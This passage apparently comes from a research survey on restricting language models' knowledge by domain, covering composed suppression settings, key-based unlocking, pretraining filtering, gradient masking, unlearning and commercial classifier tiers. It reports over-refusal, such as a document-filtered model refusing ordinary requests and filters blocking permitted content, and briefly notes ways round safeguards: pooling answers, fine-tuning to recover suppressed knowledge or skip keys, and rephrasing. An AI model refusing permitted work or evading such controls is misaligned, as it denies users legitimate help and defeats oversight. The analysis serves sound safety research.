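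They require security at joins because users can share answers. Suppose a receptionist may use only billing and, like the student, may not see patient records. The search might suppress the records through control 1 for the student and through control 2 for the receptionist. Each setting would pass a test on its own, but their join has both controls back at 10, and a model with that setting could answer questions about the records.

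Vanagas and colleagues prove that the join is the lowest setting that covers all the members of a group. They also prove that the group can do at least as well on every domain as its best member in that domain, by sending the question to that member and sharing the answer. When two users cooperate, each question still goes to a model at one user's setting. Requiring the join to pass is therefore a cautious rule, because nobody runs the model at the join.

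The hospital can make the rule easier to satisfy by using the same patient-records setting, P, for both users. If x and y are their other restrictions, ∧ is the meet and ∨ is the join, then in this lattice:

(P ∧ x) ∨ (P ∧ y) = P ∧ (x ∨ y)

The right-hand side is never above P, so the records stay at least as restricted as P alone would make them. The experiment includes no such case, because each setting it joins suppresses a different domain.

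The join also doesn't cover conclusions that people draw from pooled answers. The receptionist can find lithium on a patient's invoice, and the student can ask what it treats. Together they can infer the diagnosis, although no model has answered a question about patient records. A tester could ask a model at the join to make such inferences, but that would measure how well the model combines the facts, and two people with the same facts may do better than a small model.

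### Why restrictions add up differently for security and utility

The security theorem assumes monotone elicitation, which means that lowering controls never raises accuracy on the restricted domain. If this holds, a user under two restrictions can't do better on the domain than under either one alone, because the meet of the two is below both. So a domain that one restriction has suppressed stays suppressed when the hospital adds others.

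The assumption is false for individual controls. Vanagas and colleagues lowered one control at a time and measured accuracy on several groups of questions. Accuracy rose in 383 of the 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points. This can happen when part of a layer pushes the model towards a wrong answer. If the model scores a wrong option 0.2 higher than the right one, and a control contributes 0.3 to that gap, turning the control down makes the answer right.

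The proof depends on the assumption only where it compares a meet with the settings that form it. If accuracy at the meet is at most 2 points higher than at either setting, the restriction is weaker by at most 2 points. On held-out questions, no meet raised accuracy on a restricted domain by more than 2.4 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

No similar guarantee is possible for utility. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the right option a higher score than any other, and the difference is the margin. Take a pharmacology question with a margin of 1.0, and two restrictions that each reduce the margin by 0.6:

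- With either restriction, the margin is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the answer is still right.
- With both, it is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the answer is wrong.

If every question were like this one, the model would lose no accuracy under either restriction alone but all of it under both. So no formula can use the two separate losses to give a useful upper limit on the combined loss, because even when both are zero, the only safe limit is 100%.

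The problem comes from counting right answers, which hides each answer's margin, or how close it was to being wrong. A hospital that recorded margins would have some warning. In Qwen3-1.7B, the restrictions' effects on margins combined roughly linearly, with a fitted slope of 0.66, where exact addition would give 1. Of 92 questions that the model answered correctly under the biology and chemistry restrictions separately, it got 3 wrong when both applied.

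### Results on held-out questions

Vanagas and colleagues restricted biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and tested these domains with the multiple-choice questions of WMDP. They used exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice collection, for the knowledge the model should keep. The *adjacent* subjects were college biology, chemistry and computer science, and the *distant* ones were philosophy, US history, international law and macroeconomics.

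The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Qwen3-1.7B lost on held-out questions, compared with the same model with every control at its maximum. A negative figure means accuracy rose. The last column shows perplexity on ordinary text, relative to that unrestricted model.

| Restriction | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Adjacent | Distant | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.09 |
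| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.10 |
| Cyber | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 1.12 |
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.18 |
| Biology and cyber | 5.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.22 |
| Chemistry and cyber | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.27 |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.37 |

These restrictions are very weak. The unrestricted model answered about 65% of the held-out biology questions correctly, and the biology restriction lowered that to about 61%. The paper's standard for separation is chance, which is 25% here, and none of these settings brings biology accuracy near it.

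The settings are also hardly selective. The biology restriction reduced performance on chemistry more than on biology, and on history and law almost as much. The cyber restriction reduced performance on biology and chemistry but slightly improved it on cybersecurity. Vanagas and colleagues found no cyber setting within the 10% perplexity limit, so they used the one that exceeded it least.

Cybersecurity was so resistant because the model knew less about it to begin with, which left fewer correct answers for the restriction to disrupt. On questions that the unrestricted model had answered correctly, the restriction affected cybersecurity about as much as biology, while chemistry was unusually easy to disrupt.

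The results looked much better on the search questions than on held-out ones. The chemistry restriction lowered chemistry accuracy by 16.0 points on the search questions and 5.3 on the held-out questions. For biology the drops were 7.5 and 3.8, and for cybersecurity an apparent drop of 3.4 became a gain of 1.0. The biology restriction also seemed to improve the adjacent subjects by 2.9 points on the search questions, but it lowered them by 1.7 on the held-out questions. A search through many settings tends to pick those that happen to fail on the questions it uses. This gap is a good reason to distrust suppression figures reported without a held-out test, and few papers on access control measure it.

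To study combinations more broadly, Vanagas and colleagues took 13 settings (three for biology, four for chemistry and six for cybersecurity) and formed all 54 pairs from different domains, plus 24 triples. They compared each combination with each of its settings, making 180 comparisons. In 102 comparisons on the search questions, the combination suppressed the setting's domain less than the setting did alone. This happened in only 35 comparisons on held-out questions, where combining settings deepened suppression by an average of 2.8 points for biology and chemistry and 1.8 for cybersecurity.

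They conclude that security composes, meaning that one restriction doesn't undo another. That seems right for these settings, but some of the extra suppression is probably general damage to the model. Neither the biology restriction nor the cyber restriction was meant to suppress chemistry, but together they lowered the chemistry score by 9.4 points and raised perplexity by 22% compared with the unrestricted model.

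In Qwen3-1.7B, the utility loss from the three restrictions combined was close to the sum of their separate losses. On the distant subjects, the separate losses add up to 3.9 points, and the measured loss was 3.7. On the adjacent subjects, the sum is 4.6 and the measured loss was 4.1. These losses also represent small numbers of questions. The adjacent figures move in steps of about 0.6 points, so each step is probably one question out of about 170.

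SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model from a different family, came much closer to the worst case. No single restriction changed its accuracy on the distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1. However, the single restrictions had already exceeded the perplexity limit, so they were harmless only in terms of exam accuracy. Suppression was again weak on held-out questions. The biology restriction lowered biology accuracy by 6.1 points and the cybersecurity restriction lowered cybersecurity accuracy by 2.5, while the chemistry restriction raised chemistry accuracy by 4.1.

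### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Lower accuracy could also mean that the model still has the answer internally but no longer outputs it. To check, Vanagas and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's final internal state. If the model's accuracy falls but the probe's doesn't, the restriction has hidden the knowledge. On held-out questions, the gap between the two was 13% of what pure hiding would produce for biology, 7% for chemistry and −5% for cybersecurity.

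They conclude that the settings remove knowledge, as far as a linear probe can detect. But accuracy had fallen by only a few points, so there was little removal to examine. The chemistry probe also recovered the model's knowledge poorly. With no restriction in place, it got 34% of answers right, against 48% for the model itself.

They had also hoped to detect hidden knowledge from outside, with ordinary queries. They predicted in advance that it would tend to reappear when a second restriction was added. Results on the search questions strongly supported this (a correlation of 0.88), but on held-out questions the correlation was −0.39 and not significant, and they reported the test as a failure.

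### How far the results carry

The argument about margins applies to a model of any size, because it concerns how scores turn into right and wrong answers. The measurements are much less general, because both models have 1.7 billion parameters and subjects may be easier or harder to separate in larger ones. Choosing among four options is also easier than producing an answer unaided, so a user who scores 61% on biology questions might get much less from open-ended ones. But a user can rephrase a question many times, and the experiment didn't include anyone who adapted to the restriction. A user who had the weights could turn the controls back up.

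None of the test questions needs two domains, so the pharmacist's joint questions were not tested. She is restricted only on billing, so she would probably lose less than the student, who is under two restrictions. Adapters tend to interfere more as a user gains permissions, but with this method the damage builds up as a user loses them. In a hospital with ten domains, someone with access to two would be under eight restrictions.

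*Locket*, the scheme for paid features, also combines several restrictions, which it enforces by making the model refuse. Its locks worked for up to eight features at once, with minor failures from six onwards. But refusals leave the knowledge in place, so this result provides little evidence about suppressing it.

The hospital could instead search for one setting that suppresses all eight domains together. Vanagas and colleagues report that joint searches found combined settings within the perplexity limit, whereas combining separately chosen settings never did. The hospital would need to run a search for every profile, but would fine-tune the model only once. For one model, fine-tuning took 23 GPU-hours and the later steps took about 22, mostly for the searches for the three domains.

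### Opening a restriction with a key

Another approach keeps all the domains in shared weights and gives authorised users a secret key. In *SUDOLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a key of ten random tokens, which the user puts in the system prompt. They trained the model on pairs of responses to restricted questions, so that it would prefer the full answer if the key was present and a refusal otherwise.

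With medicine as the restricted domain, the modified Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly chose whether to answer or refuse in 99.8% of cases. Key holders lost nothing on medical questions, scoring 92.5 compared with 91.8 for a model with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. They lost a little general ability, scoring 63.9 on MMLU compared with 65.2 for the original model and 64.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. Random wrong keys of three lengths never worked.

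However, the unrestricted questions in this test were easy to recognise because GPT-4 had written them to be unrelated to medicine. The clerk's questions about drugs on an invoice would be much closer to the boundary with medicine. The restricted knowledge also stays fully active in the weights, and an attacker who can fine-tune such a model may not need the key.

SUDOLM has only one key, and it unlocks everything. Its holder can use the whole model for questions that span domains, so nothing is lost by combining separate parts. But the hospital couldn't give the clerk access to billing without also giving him access to patient records. Liu and colleagues leave multiple keys to future work.

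*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) describes a system with three keys, one each for general questions, code and mathematics. The system scrambles the model's internal state just before the output layer, and the right key reverses the scrambling. On two small models, the right key produced a useful answer for 91% to 96% of prompts, while a wrong key did so for at most 10%.

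The tests were small and used one key at a time. Every request has a single role, so someone with both the code and the mathematics keys would have to choose one before asking for a program that solves an equation. Khan didn't test such questions. Since all three roles share one fine-tuned model, the mathematics key might well be enough to get an answer, but then the keys wouldn't separate the two domains very strictly.

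### Keys for published weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a key designed to work even after a developer publishes the weights. The key is a list of swaps that exchange attention heads and feedforward neurons between layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. The rearranged model has abilities that the public arrangement lacks.

Swapping parts of an ordinary model damages it. Rearranging 5% of Qwen3-8B's weights lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 74.7% to 50.8%. El Feghali and colleagues therefore pretrain both arrangements together on public text. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, while the rest learn from both, so the public model relies less on the swappable weights. The developer then fine-tunes only the swappable weights on private data, in the keyed arrangement, with a penalty for any change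 in the public model's predictions. Pretraining took about 6% more steps to reach the same quality on public text.

The tests used models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. In one test, the keyed arrangement of the smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly, and the public arrangement recalled none of them. After an attacker fine-tuned the public arrangement on half the biographies, it still recalled nothing from the other half, the same result as fine-tuning a model that had never seen any of them. A partial key was almost useless unless the attacker had more than 90% of the full key.

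These results are encouraging for isolated facts such as payroll entries. But the researchers assigned jobs, hobbies and salaries at random, so knowing one person's details didn't help in guessing another's. The test therefore doesn't measure how the method would handle a domain where public knowledge reveals part of the answer. El Feghali and colleagues don't claim cryptographic security, and they found that the sizes of the weights partly reveal which ones the key moves.

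A test with several private domains used three keys on separate sets of weights, with German, Turkish and Spanish as the private data. The tiers are cumulative, so a user at the second tier applies the first two keys and gets German and Turkish, and a user at the third gets all three languages. The model learned the added language at each tier, and the earlier tiers kept theirs.

So a user with two keys does get both domains here, and the measurements show that adding a tier needn't destroy the one below. But El Feghali and colleagues measured prediction error on one language at a time. They didn't test a task that needs both, such as translating German into Turkish. The training penalty also protects each lower tier only in its own arrangement, so it has no term that preserves German in the arrangement the top-tier user runs.

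A cumulative order doesn't suit the hospital either. The pharmacist has patient records but not billing, and the clerk has billing but not patient records, so neither can rank above the other. Because the keys act on separate weights, a user could in principle apply the first and third without the second. Pretraining never included that combination, though, and the damage to Qwen3-8B suggests that an untrained combination may work poorly. The developer could train more combinations, but El Feghali and colleagues tested only the cumulative ones.

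## What removing one domain does to the subjects next to it

Turning down biology in Qwen3-1.7B also worsened its answers in chemistry, history and law, but the subjects were already mixed together in that model before the restriction was applied. Even leaving a domain out of the training data can weaken other subjects, because texts about one subject teach a model a good deal about related ones.

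### Why subjects overlap

Vaccine design, which most developers want to support, depends on virology, which some of them want to restrict. A vaccine shows the immune system a harmless form or piece of a virus. To choose the piece, a designer needs to know facts from virology, such as which proteins lie on the virus's surface and how quickly they change. Papers in both fields use words such as "strain", "antigen" and "host cell", and a model learns what these words mean from every text that uses them. Researchers in both fields also grow viruses in cells, sequence their genomes and measure antibodies in blood.

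Some of the lost material also appears in other subjects. Papers on bacteria explain how to sequence a genome, so a model trained without virology papers can probably still learn the method. But a fact that appears only in virology papers is lost to every user, including the vaccine designer.

So a lot depends on where the developer draws the boundary. This table is a rough guess at what a vaccine designer would lose under three boundaries of increasing width:

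| Question | Remove only work on making viruses more dangerous | Remove all virology papers | Remove everything on infectious disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the flu vaccine change every year? | Kept | Mostly kept | Lost |
| Which surface protein should a vaccine against a new virus target? | Mostly kept | Lost | Lost |
| Which kinds of mutation make a vaccine less effective? | Partly lost | Lost | Lost |

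The question about mutations doesn't fit well anywhere in this table, because vaccine designers have to ask it and so does anyone who wants a virus to escape a vaccine.

Researchers draw the boundary around a removed domain differently even when they use the same exam, as with the virology questions in MMLU. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, count these questions as medicine, the domain they want to remove, so a low score is a success. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, want to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, and they leave the virology questions out of both their general and their biology scores because the questions overlap too much with that knowledge. If a vaccine designer lost access to all of the virology material, the loss would count as a success in the first study and wouldn't appear in the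 second study's measures of harmless knowledge.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the effect on neighbouring subjects directly. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), is a form of gradient routing. It reserves a few attention heads and feedforward neurons in every layer for the domain that the developer wants to remove. What happens next depends on the label of the text:

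1. With text labelled as restricted, the whole model makes the prediction. The training program then sets the gradients of all the unreserved weights to zero, so only the reserved weights learn.
2. With text labelled as safe, the program switches the reserved weights off, and the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
3. With unlabelled text, training proceeds normally and every weight can learn.

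After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The earlier method by Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at a layer's output, which also changed the gradients of weights further back and disturbed their training. SGTM calculates every gradient as usual, then discards the unwanted ones.

Shilov and colleagues tested how well the method works when some labels are missing. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and then removed Spanish. The model then predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled text. This result may not hold for two sciences, which are much harder to tell apart than two languages.

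The more realistic experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classifier assigned each article a topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward neurons in each layer. It treated 90% of the non-biology articles as unlabelled and 10% as safe.

For comparison, a *weak* filter removed only the biology articles. A *strict* filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which were likely to contain more biology. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one, so other articles replaced the removed ones.

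Shilov and colleagues report their results as compute penalties, which the table shows as compute ratios (a 7% penalty is a ratio of 0.93). These ratios aren't directly comparable with those from Roland and colleagues, because Shilov and colleagues fitted their reference curve to finished models of four sizes, while Roland and colleagues used checkpoints from a single run.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
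|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The weak filter nearly isolates collateral loss. It kept every article labelled as medicine, chemistry or environment, and the filtered model trained on slightly more of them than the unfiltered model did. The filtered model was still worse at those subjects, presumably because the removed biology articles had also covered them. It did better at culture, geography and history, so testing only those subjects would suggest that the filter had improved the model.

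The size of the loss is uncertain. The weak filter freed only about 4% of the training for other articles, which seems too little to explain a 10% gain in general knowledge. The biology articles may also have been taking up capacity in a small model, or the conversion from loss to compute may be imprecise, which would make the 7% rough too.

The strict filter looks like a poor trade-off. It cut the ratio on the neighbouring subjects from 0.93 to 0.33, mostly because it removed those subjects outright, while barely changing the ratio on biology. It was slightly harder to undo, since an attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore the lost performance, compared with 85 million for the weak filter. SGTM also took 92 million, while RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to restricted text, took 13 million. Shilov and colleagues add that a much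 larger model might learn a lot from the few biology texts that escape a filter, so either filter could work less well in practice than it does here.

The SGTM paper concludes that SGTM offers a better trade-off than either filter, because it has the highest loss on biology at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects. The paper's curves support this, but they compare the finished SGTM model with filtered models partway through training. A developer with a fixed budget would choose between finished models. The finished model trained with the weak filter is far better at medicine, chemistry and environment, while SGTM removes slightly more knowledge of biology. For most purposes, the weak filter seems the better choice.

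SGTM reduces the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects much more than the weak filter does, probably because of absorption. Medicine articles were mostly unlabelled, so they trained the reserved weights too, and removing those weights also removed whatever they had learned from the articles. The labelled biology articles can't explain the difference, because the remaining weights don't learn from them under either method.

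Whether this counts as damage again depends on how the restricted domain is defined. For example, an article on diabetes explains how cells take up sugar. If the domain is biology as a subject, SGTM correctly removed that explanation. If it is only the articles that Wikipedia files under biology, a user with access to medicine has lost information she was allowed to have.

For access control, the reserved weights must also work when they are on. They barely did in the default version, where the full model's ratio on biology was 0.15. A looser version reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology text update some of the shared weights. Its ratio on biology was 0.70 with the reserved weights on and 0.12 with them off. With them on, its ratio on the neighbouring subjects was 0.97. A hospital would probably prefer this version, though it removes biology less thoroughly than either filter does.

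### What an unchanged average can hide

MMLU covers 57 subjects. If two of them each lose 10 points and the others stay the same, the average across subjects falls by about 0.35 points (20/57), which most researchers would report as no change. A filtering study therefore has to test the nearby subjects separately.

O'Brien and colleagues did so in a much larger experiment than the one on Wikipedia, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list drawn from papers on biological risks, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, a weaker version added a classifier that checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, keeping the share of scientific text roughly constant.

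The filtered models fell to about chance on questions about biological threats when they had to score each answer on its own. They also resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities on general tests, which included the other 53 MMLU subjects, common sense and reading.

The paper tested adjacent science with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, and it describes the effect on its whole group of general tests as minor. But these questions aren't very close to the boundary, since a student can learn about cell division or inheritance without reading a virology paper. The subjects nearest to the filter were virology and medical genetics, which the paper set aside, so the tests don't cover the vaccine designer's questions.

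There is some reason to expect losses in that gap. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter's precision was only 44% when it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Much of that was probably ordinary biology.

O'Brien and colleagues also found a possible remedy. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. They suggest that a provider could give only trusted users access to a database of such papers, which might let the vaccine designer use the model for virology again. However, they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model can reason about a field that was mostly missing from its training data.

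Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar study, *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering*, in the same month. They also used a classifier to find whole documents to remove, in their case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites their study among earlier ones in which filtering weakened performance in the filtered domain and left performance elsewhere largely intact. This summary groups distant subjects such as poetry with closer ones such as immunology, so it doesn't show how filtering affected the nearest subjects.

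### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a long article on farming isn't thrown away because of one paragraph about animal diseases. They wanted to remove medicine but keep biology, a neighbouring subject. A small classifier labels each token using the words on both sides of it, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The training program then either ignores the model's error on medical tokens or replaces those tokens with a blank marker.

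They tested many settings of this classifier on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At any given loss on medical text, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did. Token filtering's advantage in removing medical knowledge grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the training compute to match the token-filtered model on medical text, compared with about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model.

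After instruction tuning, the token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, but their scores in non-biological science and the humanities were unaffected. The paper's main text reports no noticeable loss on any of the retained subjects, including biology, but the chart's caption says that token filtering slightly reduced biology scores.

I expect the loss in performance near the boundary between medicine and biology to be larger than the scores on biology text suggest. Rathi and Radford removed medical documents from their non-medical test sets, then removed unrelated tokens from what was left. This makes sense for measuring biology by itself, but it probably deletes passages where the two subjects meet, which a biologist who works on disease needs.

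Document filtering can also lead a model to refuse questions on permitted subjects that it could still answer, and exam scores would not show this. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained with blank markers refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals.

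### Proteins, where the boundary is easier to draw

The best evidence that removing a domain can do little harm to neighbouring subjects comes from protein language models, which predict missing amino acids in a protein's sequence much as a language model predicts words. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters and used viral proteins as the restricted domain.

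The experiment used four filters, each wider than the last. The narrowest removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data. The widest removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms, 4.8% of the data. At 650 million parameters, the error on viral proteins rose by 0.102 nats (the usual unit of loss) with the narrowest filter and 0.161 with the widest. Removing 42 times as many sequences increased the effect by only about 60%.

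Filtering changed the error on 3,000 non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats at any model size. The largest models predicted the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins as well as before, but became clearly worse at predicting them in viral proteins. In one test of predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, filtering improved the non-viral score by 0.6 percentage points.

Narrowly filtering out viruses that infect humans had little effect on the viral families left in, which are the closest neighbours in this experiment. Most of the exceptions were families with too few test sequences for a reliable estimate. Checking the closest neighbours is a much stricter test than taking a general average, and the result favours filtering, though each model was trained only once.

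Proteins are an unusually favourable case. A database records which organism each sequence comes from, and no sequence covers two viruses. Maiwald and colleagues also found that their models learned a viral family mainly from that family's own sequences. When a model learns so little about one domain from another's data, removing that data does little harm to its knowledge of the first. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that this isn't true of biology and medicine.

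The widest filter removed non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones. But the non-viral test sample covers proteins of every kind, so even here the average might barely change if the model got worse only on close relatives of viral proteins.

### How unlearning spreads the damage

Filtering harms neighbouring subjects because the model is never trained on certain texts, while unlearning harms them by changing weights the model already uses for them. A common unlearning method trains the model to make worse predictions on restricted text, but this objective does not confine the change to the restricted subject.

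*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives several reasons why the damage spreads. Harmless and hazardous requests in the same field use the same words, so a model's early layers represent them similarly and only later layers separate them. A network also stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

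A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose a layer receives the numbers (2, 0) for a harmless question and (2, 1) for a hazardous one. Unlearning subtracts (2, 1) from one row of the layer's weights, in order to weaken its response to the hazardous question. The response to any input changes by the product of the two lists of numbers:

- hazardous question: −(2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = −5
- harmless question: −(2 × 2 + 1 × 0) = −4

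The harmless question suffers almost as much, because most of its representation is the same.

Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) tries to prevent this by restricting the update to directions that harmless questions don't use:

1. Collect harmless questions that closely resemble the hazardous ones, and record the input h that each token sends to the layer.
2. Average the products hhᵀ into one matrix, and find the main directions of that matrix. Keep enough of them, as the columns of V, to account for 95% of the harmless activity.
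3. Compute P = I − VVᵀ, which removes those directions from any input.
4. Train an adapter to make the model worse at hazardous text, but apply P to the adapter's input, so that the layer computes Wh + BAPh.

If h lies within the protected directions, then Ph = 0 and the adapter can't change the answer. In the example, the protected direction is the first number, so the allowed update shrinks to (0, 1). The harmless question now changes by 0, but the hazardous one changes by only −1 instead of −5, because the update can't act on anything the two questions share. Ronchetti also describes a version that edits the weights in one calculation, without training.

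The protection has limits even on paper. It leaves out the last 5% of the harmless activity, and it covers only the kinds of question in the first step. The experiments used pairs of harmless and hazardous questions from a benchmark called ConceptGuard, with 2,076 pairs for calibration and 519 for testing. The hazardous training text was about cyberattacks. These are the results for the adapter version, in percent:

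| Model | Cybersecurity questions (WMDP), before and after | MMLU, before and after | Harmless requests not refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 100.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 | 100.0 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 99.8 |

The last column counts how often the model answers instead of refusing, whether or not the answer is right. Ronchetti calls this "boundary accuracy" and presents it as evidence that harmless expertise survives. Granite's boundary accuracy stayed near 100% even though the model lost 20 points on MMLU. In the test on Qwen, an adapter trained without any protection also lost nothing by this measure. So the experiment doesn't show whether a security engineer would still get correct answers to legitimate questions, which the method was meant to preserve.

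The method changed what the models refuse. Qwen's compliance with the hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%. But it retained nearly all its cybersecurity knowledge, and Ronchetti accepts that the method mostly steers the model towards refusal. Only Granite lost much of the restricted knowledge, and it lost general knowledge too. When Ronchetti raised the protected share to 99%, Granite's MMLU score recovered to 43.3%, but its cybersecurity score also rose, to 33.3%.

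This could mean that the two kinds of knowledge can't be separated, or that the calibration questions protected harmless requests close to the hazardous ones but not questions about history and law. Scores for each MMLU subject would help to settle which explanation is right.

### Is filtering nearly free?

The evidence for filtering is strong but limited. Filtering caused no measurable loss in unrelated subjects in the studies of text and protein models, and on Wikipedia it improved performance in those subjects. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removes more knowledge of the target domain as models grow for medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same for viral proteins, consistent with the results for GRAM.

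On the opposing view, it may be impossible to remove one subject without harming another that shares facts with it. Roland and colleagues concede that this applies to every method, including their own. Shilov and colleagues go further, arguing that removing biology inherently harms related subjects. They expect a perfect filter to do more harm than their weak one, which left a lot of biology in articles about medicine.

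If they are right, existing filters may do little harm to neighbouring subjects partly because they miss some of the material they target. When a filter misses a passage in an immunology review on how a virus enters a cell, the model can still answer a vaccine designer's questions, but it also learns some virology. A better classifier would remove that passage and both effects with it. Large web datasets repeat common facts, which probably reduces the loss to neighbouring subjects in the same way.

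I think the two sides are mostly describing different distances from the boundary. The evidence for a negligible cost is good for history, fair for school biology and almost absent for vaccine design. A better experiment would apply the nested filters of the protein study to ordinary text, starting with papers on making viruses more dangerous and widening to all of virology and then infectious disease. At each width, the researchers would need:

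- **Questions at several distances**, written by people who work in the field, with the facts that each one requires. Vaccine researchers would write the nearest permitted questions, and graders would score whether the answers are correct.
- **A control model** that loses the same amount of randomly chosen scientific text. Replacement text can improve a model and hide a local loss, as it may have done on Wikipedia, so both models should get the same amount of training and the same share of science.
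- **Several model sizes**, since a cost that shrinks with scale matters much less than one that stays.

If clean separation is possible, at least one filter will lower the score on the restricted questions as far as the widest filter does, while the score on the vaccine questions stays level with the control. If it isn't, every filter that lowers the restricted score will also lower the vaccine score. The answer may well differ between questions. Under almost any filter, a model could still explain why the flu vaccine is given yearly, because so many ordinary health pages cover it, but it could lose the ability to explain the choice of surface protein as soon as the virology papers are removed.

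## Tiers set at the level of the service

The large commercial services restrict access to knowledge without removing it from the model. Every customer's question goes to a model that has learned virology and cybersecurity. Trained refusals, classifiers (programs that sort text by subject and risk) and account permissions then determine what the customer receives.

### One question on its way through the checks

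Suppose the hospital's security engineer learns of a published flaw in its infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. She asks whether someone on the hospital's network could use the flaw to change the rate, and which drugs she should move to other pumps first. This is a joint question because it involves both pharmacology, which is open to every customer, and cybersecurity, much of which is restricted. She has approval for defensive security work.

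OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the checks around the company's flagship model. Her question would pass through them roughly like this:

1. **The account.** The service looks up her access tier. If she hasn't switched on the stronger login protection that her tier requires, she gets standard access despite her approval. If OpenAI's monitoring has marked her account as higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests.
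2. **The model.** Astra writes an answer or declines, following its safety training.
3. **Activation classifiers.** In higher-risk uses, these monitor the model's internal state as it writes. If the pattern suggests harmful content, the service pauses the text until a separate check clears or blocks it.
4. **The topic classifier.** A fast program tests whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A question about a flaw in a pump almost certainly does, so it goes on to the next check.
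5. **The safety reasoner.** A slower model, trained for this job, compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. Approved users get a more permissive setting.

*Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's public model, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying a model's abilities and building advanced AI. An older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead.

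This fallback is an odd kind of access control because it still answers the engineer's questions about the restricted subject, only with a less capable model.

### Why the permitted half is lost too

Astra can answer part of a question and decline the rest, but the safety reasoner judges the whole response. OpenAI describes no step that removes one paragraph and delivers the others. Suppose a cautious filter gives each paragraph a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks the whole response if any paragraph scores above 0.5. The engineer's answer has three paragraphs on drugs that each score 0.05 and one on the flaw that scores 0.6. The filter blocks all four, although a nurse could look up everything in the three on drugs.

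A fallback model reduces this cost. If the main model answers a share *a* of joint questions correctly, the checks wrongly stop a share *b* of them, and the replacement gets a share *f* of the stopped questions right, the loss is:

b × (a − f)

This assumes that the stopped questions are no harder than the others. With invented figures of 80% for *a* and 20% for *b*, a plain refusal (*f* = 0) lowers the overall score by 16 points. A fallback model that scores 60% reduces the loss to 4 points. The weaker model also answers the pharmacology half, so even that part of the reply may get worse.

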